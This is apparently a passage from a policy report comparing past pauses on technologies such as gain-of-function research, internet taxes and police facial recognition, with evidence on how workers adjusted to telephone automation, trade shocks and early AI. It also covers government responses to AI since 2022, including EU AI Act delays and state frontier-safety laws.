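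Three years of delay produced a careful study but a weak institution. The delay hurt researchers whose projects had been stopped, but they had no power to end it, and the officials who did have that power lost nothing by taking longer.

The government issued a broader policy in 2024, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended federal funding for work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research. The office missed its deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

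The replacement came out on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for seven kinds of work instead of reviewing them case by case. A single independent body will examine borderline proposals, normally within 90 days. Agencies had 90 days to set up that body and 120 days, until mid-November, to issue guidance. Universities have until January 2027 to create their own review committees. The ban does not cover private research, and a working group is to consider what to do about that research.

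NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirms that the projects NIH has flagged will stay paused until the agency sets its own requirements. On 13 November, NIH issued guidance on a related policy on screening synthetic DNA orders, which Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* lists with deadlines in 2027. By the time NIH issued this guidance, the suspension had lasted a year and a half, although it was supposed to accompany four months of drafting.

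Twelve years after the first pause, experts still disagreed about which experiments were dangerous. About half of the 40 projects that stopped in 2025 were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy. In the same report, Lipsitch said the new rules could prove too loose or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

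### The internet tax moratorium

In October 1998, Congress barred states and cities for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access or taxing online sales more heavily than other sales. Congress wanted time to work out a national approach before thousands of local authorities each made their own. The pause restrained governments rather than a technology, as did the European Union's later postponement of parts of its AI Act.

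The same law created a commission of 19 people from business and from federal, state and local government, and gave it 18 months to report. It reported on time, in April 2000, but its members were divided. The chairman, Governor Jim Gilmore of Virginia, wanted to keep the internet free of tax, while other members from state and local government wanted a way to collect sales tax from online shops. Formal recommendations required a two-thirds majority, and no proposal on the main questions won one. A majority led by the business members still sent Congress its own proposals, including a longer moratorium.

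Congress extended the moratorium in 2001, 2004 and 2007, but let it lapse for about 13 months during that period. From 2014 it passed a series of short extensions, and in February 2016 it made the ban permanent. States that had taxed internet access before the moratorium had to stop by mid-2020.

A period for study had turned into a tax exemption that benefited internet providers and their customers and cost states revenue. Each expiry date forced Congress to return to the subject, but extending the ban was always easiest, because legislators who let it end would have looked as if they were raising taxes. On the harder question of sales tax, the states made useful progress themselves by simplifying their rules, and the Supreme Court settled the matter in 2018.

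### Amazon and the police

On 10 June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, Amazon announced that it would not let police use its facial recognition software, Rekognition, for a year. The company hoped this would give Congress enough time to pass suitable rules, and offered to help. IBM had just left the facial recognition business, and Microsoft said the next day that it would not sell the technology to police until there was a national law.

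In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition software, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. A 2019 study found that the software was much worse at identifying the sex of dark-skinned women than of light-skinned men. Amazon disputed the methods of both tests.

Nobody in Congress was responsible for producing a law by June 2021. Members introduced a bill to stop federal agencies from using facial recognition, and reintroduced it in later sessions. The House twice passed a police reform bill that would have restricted the technology on body cameras, but the Senate did not pass it. Members disagreed about whether to ban facial recognition or require accuracy standards and warrants. In May 2021 Amazon extended the halt until further notice. By early 2026 Congress had still not passed a law on police use of facial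 recognition.

Vermont banned nearly all police use of facial recognition in October 2020, Massachusetts set limits that December, and Maine passed a strict law in 2021. In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using the technology without the legislature's permission, then allowed it again the next year under accuracy standards. By the end of 2024 about fifteen states had some kind of limit. Amazon's halt probably had little to do with these laws. Washington State had passed its law in March 2020, before the halt, and some cities had banned the technology in 2019. Legislators faced far more pressure from the protests over policing and from newspaper reports of innocent men arrested after false matches.

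The halt did not delay the technology much either, because police could buy it from other companies, such as Clearview AI. It also had limits. In early 2024 a Justice Department list showed that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition to examine images and video, though Amazon denied that this broke its promise. Amazon probably gained from the announcement, since it had little police business to lose and the halt ended months of criticism.

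### When people used the time

The table compares the cases on four conditions that might explain whether anybody used the time well.

| Pause | Deadline | Body with a task | Agreement on the problem | A losing party that could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | Informal | FCC, which also made the rules | On interference, not on UHF | None |
| Recombinant DNA | Conference date | Conference organizers and NIH committee | Broad, among biologists | The biologists |
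| Gain-of-function | Target of under a year | Advisory board | Little | None |
| Internet taxes | Three years, by law | Commission of 19 | Little | None |
| Facial recognition | One year, by announcement | None | Partial | Amazon, which lost little |

Deadlines had surprisingly little effect. Congress and Amazon set the clearest expiry dates, and both eventually made their pauses indefinite. The date of the Asilomar conference mattered more, perhaps because 150 people had traveled there and would leave on the last day with or without a statement.

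Assigning the work to a named body helped more. In the four cases where this happened, each body produced something, even if it was only a split report. In the facial recognition case, no body was assigned the work, and Congress produced nothing. But bodies that could only give advice depended on others to act on it. The policy that followed the biosecurity board's report took 19 months, and Congress never resolved the issue that had divided the tax commission. The FCC and NIH could put their own conclusions into effect.

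Agreement is hard to judge in hindsight, because people who have reached a decision seem to have agreed all along. The biologists at Asilomar argued for three days, but they shared a narrow question, how to contain certain experiments, and a belief that having no rules would be worse for them. Each tax commissioner could hope for a better result by holding out, as in the war of attrition that Alesina and Drazen describe. Stalemate was a good result for those who opposed taxes, because the moratorium continued.

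Only the biologists were both clearly losing by a pause and able to end it. People in that position can make a pause useful by finishing the work it was meant for, or end it early by simply resuming their research. The biologists finished their safety rules because resuming without them would have invited lawsuits and legislation, and because colleagues would have noticed. AI companies that agreed to pause would also be impatient, because they would lose money every week. They could write their own safety rules much as the biologists did, but their impatience would do little to hurry legislatures or courts.

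Pauses tended to drag on when the people with power to end them were comfortable. The owners of the 108 television stations had no reason to complain about the freeze, and internet providers lobbied to keep the moratorium. A pause benefits some people, and if frontier AI developers stopped releasing better models, the current leaders might be among them.

### How far five cases can go

Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, and five cases can cover at most five of those combinations. The recombinant DNA pause met all four conditions and went best, so we can't tell which of them mattered. The field was also small, and NIH paid for most of it, and either fact would explain the result just as well.

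The five cases are also a biased sample. Asilomar is famous because it ended in an agreement, and people who propose pausing AI often cite it for that reason. The sample leaves out forgotten failures and pauses that were proposed but never begun. All five cases are American, and in most of them somebody could stop the activity fairly easily because they controlled a license or a grant. Officials may be readier to pause something when they already intend to regulate it. If so, some of the rules would have come without a pause. The FCC, for example, had begun revising its channel table in May 1948, almost five months before the freeze.

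Including other cases could change these conclusions. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to some of their bird flu experiments. It lasted a year, so it would count as another overrun. A British pause had a different outcome. In 1999 biotechnology companies agreed with the government not to grow genetically modified crops commercially while scientists tested their effects on wildlife. The scientists planted the modified crops beside ordinary ones on farms across the country and published the first results in 2003. Fields of modified beet and oilseed rape had fewer of the weeds and seeds that farmland birds depend on than fields of the ordinary crops, while fields of modified maize had more. In 2004 the government opposed commercial growing of the modified beet and oilseed rape and gave conditional approval to the maize. Ministers had evidence for these decisions because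 the agreement stopped commercial growing but let scientists test the crops on working farms.

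## How workers and labor markets adjust to fast and slow change

Workers can adapt to a new technology without new laws, so they might make better use of extra time than legislatures do. A workforce can change as workers move to different jobs. It can also change without anyone switching jobs, as older workers retire and young people enter other occupations.

Shrinking an occupation through retirement is slow but fairly painless. If careers last 40 years and workers' ages are evenly spread, an occupation that hires nobody loses 2.5% of its original workforce each year, and takes 20 years to halve without dismissing anyone. If a technology halves the work in five years instead, retirements cover only a quarter of the lost jobs, and the other affected workers have to change occupations. This is the simplest reason to expect slower change to hurt less, though it depends on young people seeing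 the decline coming and choosing other work.

### Factory jobs after 1900 and computer jobs after 1980

Experienced workers move readily into some new jobs and hardly at all into others. In *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024) compared how American men responded to factory technologies such as electric power and the assembly line after 1900, and to information technology after 1980. They used census records to measure how much each occupation depended on the industries that used the new technology, and followed employment in about 200 occupations from 1900 to 1940 and about 300 from 1980 to 2019.

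After 1900, workers moved quickly into factory occupations. By 1920, employment had grown much faster in those occupations than in others, while manufacturing pay had hardly risen relative to pay elsewhere, which suggests that workers arrived about as fast as employers wanted them. After 1980, pay rose within a decade in the occupations that relied most on information technology, but employment in them did not grow unusually fast until after 2000. Over the 40 years of each era, employment in an occupation one standard deviation more exposed to the new technology grew by roughly an extra 20% in the factory era and an extra 10% in the computer era.

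The two periods differed mainly in whether older men moved into the growing occupations. After 1900, men aged 30 to 64 did so almost as much as younger men. After 1980, they hardly moved, and almost all the growth came from men under 30. An earlier version of the study, *Technological Transitions with Skill Heterogeneity Across Generations*, found the same age split in training, which increased strongly among young workers but only weakly among older ones.

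Adão and colleagues think the reason is how much the new jobs differed from the old ones. They scored each occupation on its manual, routine and cognitive tasks. Factory jobs involved a mix of tasks similar to other work in 1900, but computer-era jobs involved a very different mix from the work most men did in 1980. In the later period, the exposed occupations with the most unusual tasks had smaller employment gains and larger pay rises.

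The study covers only men, and it applies modern task scores to 1900 because nobody collected comparable scores then. The First World War and the Depression also affected factory jobs. But the early rise in pay is good evidence that employers wanted more workers in computer-era jobs long before many workers moved into them.

Older men had four decades to move into those jobs, and few did. If the jobs that AI creates are equally unfamiliar, a slowdown of a few years probably won't lead many experienced workers to retrain for them. Making skills easier to transfer might help more. In the model that Adão and colleagues fitted to these two episodes, making it much easier for workers to switch cuts the loss from slow adjustment by a third.

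### Telephone operators

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied an occupation that machines largely eliminated, unlike the growing occupations that Adão and colleagues studied. In 1920, about 4% of young, white, American-born working women were telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, was starting to replace them with dial telephones and mechanical switches.

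AT&T's regional companies converted to dial one city at a time, so the effect of the machines can be separated from other changes in women's work. Lawrence, Massachusetts, converted in December 1924, and Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, in March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross used company records and thousands of newspaper articles to date the change in 261 cities of up to 100,000 people. They compared each city, before and after it converted, with more than 2,500 cities that had not converted by 1940.

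A city's population explained when AT&T automated far better than any other factor examined, because large networks were the hardest to run by hand. Young women's employment had also been following similar paths in both groups of cities before automation. Both findings support the comparison, which would be misleading if AT&T had automated first where women could easily find other work.

When a city converted, the number of young women working there as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. To find out what happened to these women, Feigenbaum and Gross linked about 27,000 operators from one census to the next. Many had changed their names when they married, so the researchers used family trees that genealogists had posted online. They then compared the operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighborhoods.

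Ten years later, women who were over 25 when they worked as operators were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working if their city had converted. Among operators of all ages who still had jobs, about 10% had moved to a lower-paying occupation because of the change. In a government survey of 78 displaced operators, after a year 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found work in other industries, although many had been unemployed in between and earned less.

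Young women who reached working age after the change did much better. The share of them with jobs stayed at about 40%. Among those who worked, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share employed as typists and secretaries rose by 0.5 points and as waitresses by 0.8. Their occupations paid about 1% less on average. The estimate for total employment is not quite precise enough to rule out a loss as large as the number of operator jobs that disappeared. But much of the new secretarial work was in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests that employers found new uses for workers who had become available.

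The country as a whole automated telephone switching very slowly. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021), Feigenbaum and Gross date the invention of mechanical switching to the 1880s, and AT&T did not convert its last exchange until 1978. An operator in Lowell could keep her job 14 years longer than one in Lawrence. But in each place the changeover itself took a few minutes, after two or three years of preparation.

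That much notice should have been enough to avoid most dismissals. Up to 40% of operators left each year, so a company that stopped hiring could have halved its staff in under a year and a half. But the women who left were probably mostly young, and those who had made a career of the job were still there when the machines arrived. Slow change and high turnover therefore did little to help the workers who had the most to lose.

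### Chinese imports

American factory towns had less time to adjust to Chinese competition. Imports from China rose rapidly after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and the competition stopped intensifying around 2010. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) compared local labor markets that made many of the same goods as China with those that made few. In 2019, the more exposed places still had fewer manufacturing jobs, a smaller share of people in work and lower incomes than they would otherwise have had. Greater import competition accounted for 55% of the fall in the share of Americans working in manufacturing since 2000.

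These estimates are controversial. According to a critique published by AEI, a Washington think tank, the effect tends to shrink by more than half once researchers correct problems in the original method. Even half the original effect would be large for one country's exports.

*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) later used individual employment records to distinguish what happened to towns from what happened to the people in them. It found that after 2010, exposed places more than recovered the jobs they had lost. But the new jobs were mostly in low-paying services such as shops, restaurants and schools, and they went largely to immigrants in their first American jobs and young adults who had been below working age in 2000. The growth in these jobs was roughly ten times as large as the extra movement of former factory workers into them.

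Factory workers in exposed places became less likely to take a job in another area, contrary to what most economists had expected. By 2010, their employment rate was about one percentage point lower for each standard deviation of exposure. Employment had mostly recovered by 2019, but the workers had moved into lower-paying industries, and Autor and colleagues found that these workers never fully made up their lost earnings. Those who had initially earned the least did worst.

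Total employment in these towns recovered within about a decade, but the original workers had still not fully adjusted after almost two. To find out whether an AI slowdown had given workers enough time, a government would need to track the same people, because local employment can recover without them.

### Brazil's tariff cuts

Between 1990 and 1995, Brazil cut its average tariff from 30.5% to 12.8% on a schedule that in principle gave people some warning. It then kept tariffs fairly stable. In *Trade Reform and Regional Dynamics*, Dix-Carneiro and Kovak (2014) used 25 years of employment records to follow workers and regions. Some regions lost much more protection than others because they specialized in goods such as clothing, whose tariffs fell by more than 30 percentage points.

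The damage to the affected regions grew for more than a decade after the tariff cuts had finished. In the published version, *Trade Liberalization and Regional Dynamics* (2017), the effect on regional earnings was three times as large after 20 years as after 10. Economists would normally expect the damage to fade as people left and firms came in to hire cheaper labor, but the working-age population hardly moved. Many people lost registered jobs, spent years out of work and eventually found informal work, which usually paid less and lacked legal protections.

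Dix-Carneiro and Kovak's explanation is that capital was also slow to leave. Owners of a factory that has lost its protection may keep using its machines until they wear out, then invest somewhere else. Each closure reduces demand for local labor, while workers who can't easily move stay. A worker in such a town might have seen little reason to leave in 1995, when most of the decline was still to come.

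IEDI, a Brazilian industrial research institute, cites Dix-Carneiro and Kovak's study as a reason to give businesses and workers time to adapt to trade agreements. But the tariff cuts had already been spread over five years, and the study can't show whether that helped or whether ten years would have been better. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak deliberately ignored differences in when tariffs were cut between 1990 and 1995, because the government had chosen the order of the cuts to maintain political support.

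### Was speed the problem?

None of these studies compares the same change at two different speeds. Lowell's operators lost their jobs later than Lawrence's but just as abruptly. The Chinese and Brazilian studies compare places that faced larger and smaller shocks over the same years, so they show that larger shocks do more harm, but not whether faster ones do.

Having other jobs nearby seems to have mattered to workers at least as much as having time to adjust. Speed can't explain some of the largest differences in how they fared. China's exports grew at the same time for every country, but Germany and Switzerland lost fewer manufacturing jobs than the United States because they also sold much more to China. Telephone automation appears to have hurt young women's employment more in cities with few suitable alternatives, such as manufacturing centers, and in places where the Depression had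 weakened demand.

The evidence is most consistent with the speed of change affecting how many workers are hurt more than how badly each is hurt. When an occupation declines slowly, more of its workers retire before their jobs disappear, and fewer young people join. Those who remain at the end don't seem to find moving to other work much easier than they would have earlier, and may find it harder because they are older. Slower change could also reduce competition for the remaining jobs, as Levy Yeyati's model assumes, but these studies don't measure that.

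A slow decline that nobody notices also leaves more workers exposed. If young people keep joining an occupation for ten more years because it still seems healthy, they too will lose their jobs when it disappears.

### Time bought by protection

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts policies to help workers cope with AI into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. Going by the ordinary meaning of those words, a slowdown is a brake, a tax incentive for tools that assist workers instead of replacing them is a steer, wage insurance is a buffer and retraining is a shift. Governments have long used trade barriers as a brake, often with the stated aim of giving an industry time to adjust.

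The largest such program was in textiles and clothing. Rich countries had limited imports from poorer ones with quotas since the 1960s and 1970s, and in 1995 they began a ten-year phase-out under the World Trade Organization. The agreement required each importing country to free products that made up a given share of its 1990 imports by volume:

| Date | Additional share freed | Total |
|---|---|---|
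| January 1995 | 16% | 16% |
| January 1998 | 17% | 33% |
| January 2002 | 18% | 51% |
| January 2005 | 49% | 100% |

Almost half of the trade was therefore left to the last day, and in practice the delay was greater. Importing countries could choose which products to free first, and the list included many that had never had a quota. The United States and the European Union mostly chose those and kept the quotas that really limited imports until the end.

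When those quotas ended, imports surged. In the first three months of 2005, the United States imported more than ten times as many cotton trousers from China as a year earlier. Despite ten years' notice, neither the United States nor the European Union was ready to give up the protection, and within the year both had negotiated new limits on Chinese clothing. The American limits lasted until 2008 and the European ones until 2007.

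Workers did leave the industry during those ten years. American clothing manufacturers employed about 800,000 people in 1995 and fewer than 300,000 in 2004, because imports from Mexico, the Caribbean and elsewhere kept growing under the quotas. Protection slowed the decline, but many of the jobs that would have been at risk in 2005 had already gone. The workers who left didn't necessarily find good new jobs. Hâle Utar found that textile workers in Denmark whose employers lost quota protection against China suffered lasting earnings losses, even though the country spends heavily on retraining. Much of the damage came from the loss of skills that were useful only in manufacturing.

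Temporary protection has a mixed record with firms as well. In 1986 the Congressional Budget Office reviewed American protection for textiles, steel, shoes and cars, and concluded that it had not made those industries internationally competitive. The motorcycle maker Harley-Davidson did recover under a five-year tariff introduced in 1983, and asked the government to end it early. But Taiju Kitano and Hiroshi Ohashi later estimated that the tariff explained only about 6% of the recovery in its sales, partly because Japanese rivals avoided the tariff by making slightly smaller engines.

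The best evidence that protection can give an industry useful time comes from a new industry, not a declining one. During the Napoleonic Wars, a blockade kept British cotton yarn out of some parts of France more than others. Réka Juhász found that the better-protected regions built more mechanized spinning capacity and kept their lead after the wars. Mill owners there had a new industry to build and could copy British machines. Owners of an old shoe factory have less to gain from investing and may prefer to spend the time lobbying for longer protection. Autor and colleagues also cite recent studies finding that tariffs do little to reduce unemployment in struggling regions.

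Income protection such as wage insurance seems more useful than slowing AI for experienced workers who are unlikely to change occupation whatever the pace of change. Slowing AI is more likely to help people who have not yet chosen an occupation, and people close enough to retirement to finish their careers before AI changes their work.

### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

So far, AI seems to have most affected young workers looking for their first jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could do, and followed employment at the same firms until June 2026.

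These firms showed no sign of widespread job loss after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Their total employment grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

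Firms produced this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Fewer workers of all ages have left or lost their jobs since 2022, and among young workers the decline was at least as large in exposed occupations as in others. This is nearly the reverse of what happened to telephone operators, when older workers were hurt most and the next generation found other work. A company that adopts AI gradually can keep its existing staff and stop replacing those who leave, which protects older workers but leaves fewer openings for people who have not yet started their careers.

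There is little sign yet that young people are making up for job losses in exposed occupations by moving into other work. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in less exposed occupations grew only about as fast as that of older workers. This growth offset most of the losses, but total employment in the age group still fell by about 2%.

It is unclear how much of this is due to AI. Critics disputed the first version of the study as soon as it came out in August 2025 (Fortune, 2026), and Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not causal estimates. Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. In a related comparison, young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of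 workers with degrees in each occupation reduces this difference to 9 points, which is only weakly significant. Employers may have been cutting back on graduates for other reasons, or AI may be best at the work that graduates do.

Other results point more clearly to AI. The gap remains after excluding technology firms or computer occupations, and it kept growing long after interest rates peaked. The declines were largest in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude mainly to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in occupations where people use it mainly to assist their own work.

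Hiring fewer beginners could cause a shortage of experienced workers later. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, began his career as a junior member of its staff and learned a great deal in that job. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, thinks that AI directed by senior economists could now do 95% of it. He doesn't think AI could do the chairman's job, which is largely meetings, testimony and persuading people.

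Call center employment has declined more slowly. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reported in October 2026 that it was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak worldwide. That is about 2% a year, slow enough for normal turnover to absorb in most places. The trend differs by country, and the industry's association in the Philippines says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025. Even at this pace, many workers who move lose income. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, about half of those who moved on found other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for lower pay.

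### Students follow the job market

Students seem to have reacted to the weak market for programmers after it appeared. According to the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects enrollment records from American colleges, undergraduate enrollment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in the fall of 2026 and by 18% over two years, which implies a fall of about 7% in 2025. The gap in young people's employment had begun to open more than two years before the 2025 decline, when the subject was still among the fastest-growing at those colleges. Graduate enrollment fell by 27% over two years, but visa policy may explain part of that drop because many graduate students in the field are foreign.

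A lag of two or three years is shorter than the lag for most of the laws in this history, but a degree adds another four. In the 1970s the economist Richard Freeman argued that this delay causes cycles in engineering. High salaries attract too many students, who graduate together and push salaries down, which discourages the next group. Jaewoo Ryoo and Sherwin Rosen later found that engineering students looked ahead better than Freeman had supposed, responding to their expected careers as well as to current salaries. But looking ahead is harder after a sudden change. After the internet boom ended in 2000, the number of new computer science majors at American research universities fell by half in seven years, although demand for programmers had recovered well before then.

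One of the better arguments that slower progress would help workers is that it would make careers easier to plan. Students who started a degree in the fall of 2026 will mostly graduate in 2030, and they have to guess what AI will be able to do by then. If frontier AI advanced more slowly, the job market at enrollment would be a better guide to the one they will enter. They would still have to allow for changes in the job market as employers continued to adopt the models of 2026.

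## How governments have responded to AI since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and frontier AI has improved quickly since. If institutions act only under pressure, their responses should closely follow shocks such as an alarming new model or an accident. If they mainly need time, the best responses should come from work that began well before any shock. Dating the main responses and checking what came just before each one is a rough way to test these two explanations.

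### A pause that nobody took

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter. Its signers, who eventually numbered more than 30,000, asked all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted labs and outside experts to spend that time writing shared safety rules. They also wanted developers to help politicians set up regulators, audits, liability for harm and public funding for safety research. If the labs refused, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

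No lab announced a pause and no government imposed one, but the best public models improved little for a while. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-4's successor, and rivals took about a year to release a model that most users judged better than GPT-4. Research continued inside the companies, so this was not the pause the signers wanted, but governments had many months in which the public technology stayed roughly the same.

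Several governments acted on AI in 2023. At the end of March, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, shortly after a leak of some users' chat titles and payment details. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later with age checks and clearer privacy notices. China published draft rules for generative AI in April and final ones in July. In October, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. Two days later, Britain opened the first AI safety summit, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute to test models.

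Italy and China moved fastest, and both already had relevant rules. Italy's data protection authority used the General Data Protection Regulation, which had been in force for years. Chinese regulators had issued rules on computer-generated media a few days before ChatGPT came out.

The American and British measures were newer and proved easier to undo. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order, then less than fifteen months old, on his first day in office in January 2025. Both countries removed "safety" from their institutes' names that year. The British institute kept working and provides the secretariat for the yearly *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at the 2023 summit.

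### Europe's missing standards

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT, as a law about risky uses of AI. By December 2022, EU governments had added a short part on general-purpose models to their draft. ChatGPT then made those models the main subject of dispute, and France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for them until shortly before negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. The law entered into force in August 2024 with a full chapter on general-purpose models. ChatGPT's release changed a bill that legislators had already spent years on, as an earlier shock had changed the American drug bill of the 1930s.

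Much of the AI Act concerns *high-risk* systems, such as those that sort CVs, mark exams or assess loan applications. The law sets broad requirements, and technical standards are supposed to turn them into concrete procedures. A company that follows an official standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators assume it has met the matching part of the law. Without a standard, the company has to find its own way to prove compliance, which costs more.

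The European Commission asked Europe's two main standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards to support the AI Act in May 2023, when the law was still a draft. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). They published the first standard, on how companies should manage quality, in October 2026, 41 months after the request. The rest were still unfinished. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, and pointed their developers to a voluntary code of practice.

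Adam Leon Smith, a standards specialist, blames the slow progress on the complexity of the task, the standards bodies' limited resources and the need for consensus in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. In some areas, the Commission wanted a standard for something nobody yet knew how to do well. According to a presentation to the Council of the EU, many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard before.

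The speed of AI was probably not the main cause of the delay in Europe's AI standards. Cement technology changes slowly, yet Smith notes that the revision of Europe's cement standard has been under way for more than a decade. Companies that make connected devices also had to wait until 2025 for standards on certain cybersecurity rules. Slower AI would therefore not make the standards committees work faster, but it would give them more time and leave their drafts less out of date.

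In October 2025, to speed up their work, CEN and CENELEC had a small group of experts finish the six most delayed drafts and decided to skip the final vote on any draft that did well in public consultation, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Comments from the consultation would wait for the next version. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The deadline therefore produced some urgency, but may have lowered the standards' quality.

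### Delaying the rules instead of the technology

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus (Euronews, 2025). Under the proposal, the rules would have started 6 or 12 months after the Commission decided that companies had enough support to comply, and no later than a set date (Kennedys, *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*). Legislators replaced this formula with fixed start dates (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

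| | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The new dates are the same as the latest start dates allowed in the first version, so the change removed only the chance of an earlier start. Under the first version, finishing the standards sooner could have brought the rules into force sooner, which would have given anyone who preferred to wait less reason to help. Fixed dates remove that disincentive unless people expect another postponement.

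The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late standards and guidance, and to the late appointment of the national authorities that were supposed to enforce the rules. Consultations had also found delays in designating the bodies that check products before sale, according to a European Parliament briefing (2026). Writing a new kind of standard is hard, but appointing an authority is mostly a matter of deciding to do it. Governments had a year after the law entered into force to appoint theirs, and many took longer.

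The amendment to the EU's AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the stand-alone rules it postponed would have applied (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). Postponing part of the Act took the EU less than eight months, compared with more than three years to pass it.

By early December, four of the sixteen extra months for stand-alone systems had passed. Besides the quality standard, the main result was a draft form that certain users of high-risk systems will have to fill in to assess the effect on people's rights. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is taking comments on the form until 15 January 2027. The Commission also has until August 2027 to publish guidelines on AI in regulated products. Its guidance on how companies should monitor systems after sale is due by September 2027, which could be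 three months before companies need it.

The standards may also be ready only just in time. The quality standard took about a year from the start of public consultation to publication, even under the faster procedure. A draft that entered consultation in December 2026 and took as long would appear just as the rules began. The Commission must also review each published standard before the standard gives companies any legal protection (European Commission's *General FAQ*). In late November the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of standards more open (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

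Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU "only bought (itself) more time" by delaying its rules for high-risk AI. She considers the rules excessive, and the delay doesn't fix that. Supporters of the rules could make a similar complaint, since the technology keeps spreading before the protections take effect.

The postponement also has a lasting effect, because a company that sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A program for sorting CVs that reaches the market in November 2027 could be exempt from rules that would have covered it under the original timetable. The American television freeze had a similar result, because stations approved before it began kept their place in the market.

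### A ban within a year

The same amendment contains one of the clearest cases of governments adapting in response to harm. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualized pictures of real women and children on a large scale. The Commission's November proposal had not dealt with this. Some governments wanted to add a ban, including Ireland, according to comments collected by the Council of the EU. Finland objected to any addition, including new bans, that might delay the postponement past August.

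Parliament and the governments added the ban, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the scandal. It covers AI systems meant for making intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, as well as systems that lack reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably be made to produce either. The drafting is fairly careful, with exceptions for medical images, clothes-fitting apps and obvious cartoons.

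The ban probably passed so quickly because a bill with a hard deadline was already on its way through Parliament. It still came more than six years after a 2019 outcry over an app that undressed women in photographs. For most of that time the images were lower in quality and harder to make, but legislators made little use of the warning.

### State laws without a disaster

American states passed the first laws on frontier safety without waiting for an accident. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to test for catastrophic risks and be able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts for advice. They reported in June 2025, and he signed a milder law that September. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects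 employees who raise concerns.

California lawmakers used the year after the veto well. They had a report to work from and a sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, who was determined to try again. They also asked for much less the second time, which made agreement easier. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025 that takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois had passed one by September 2026.

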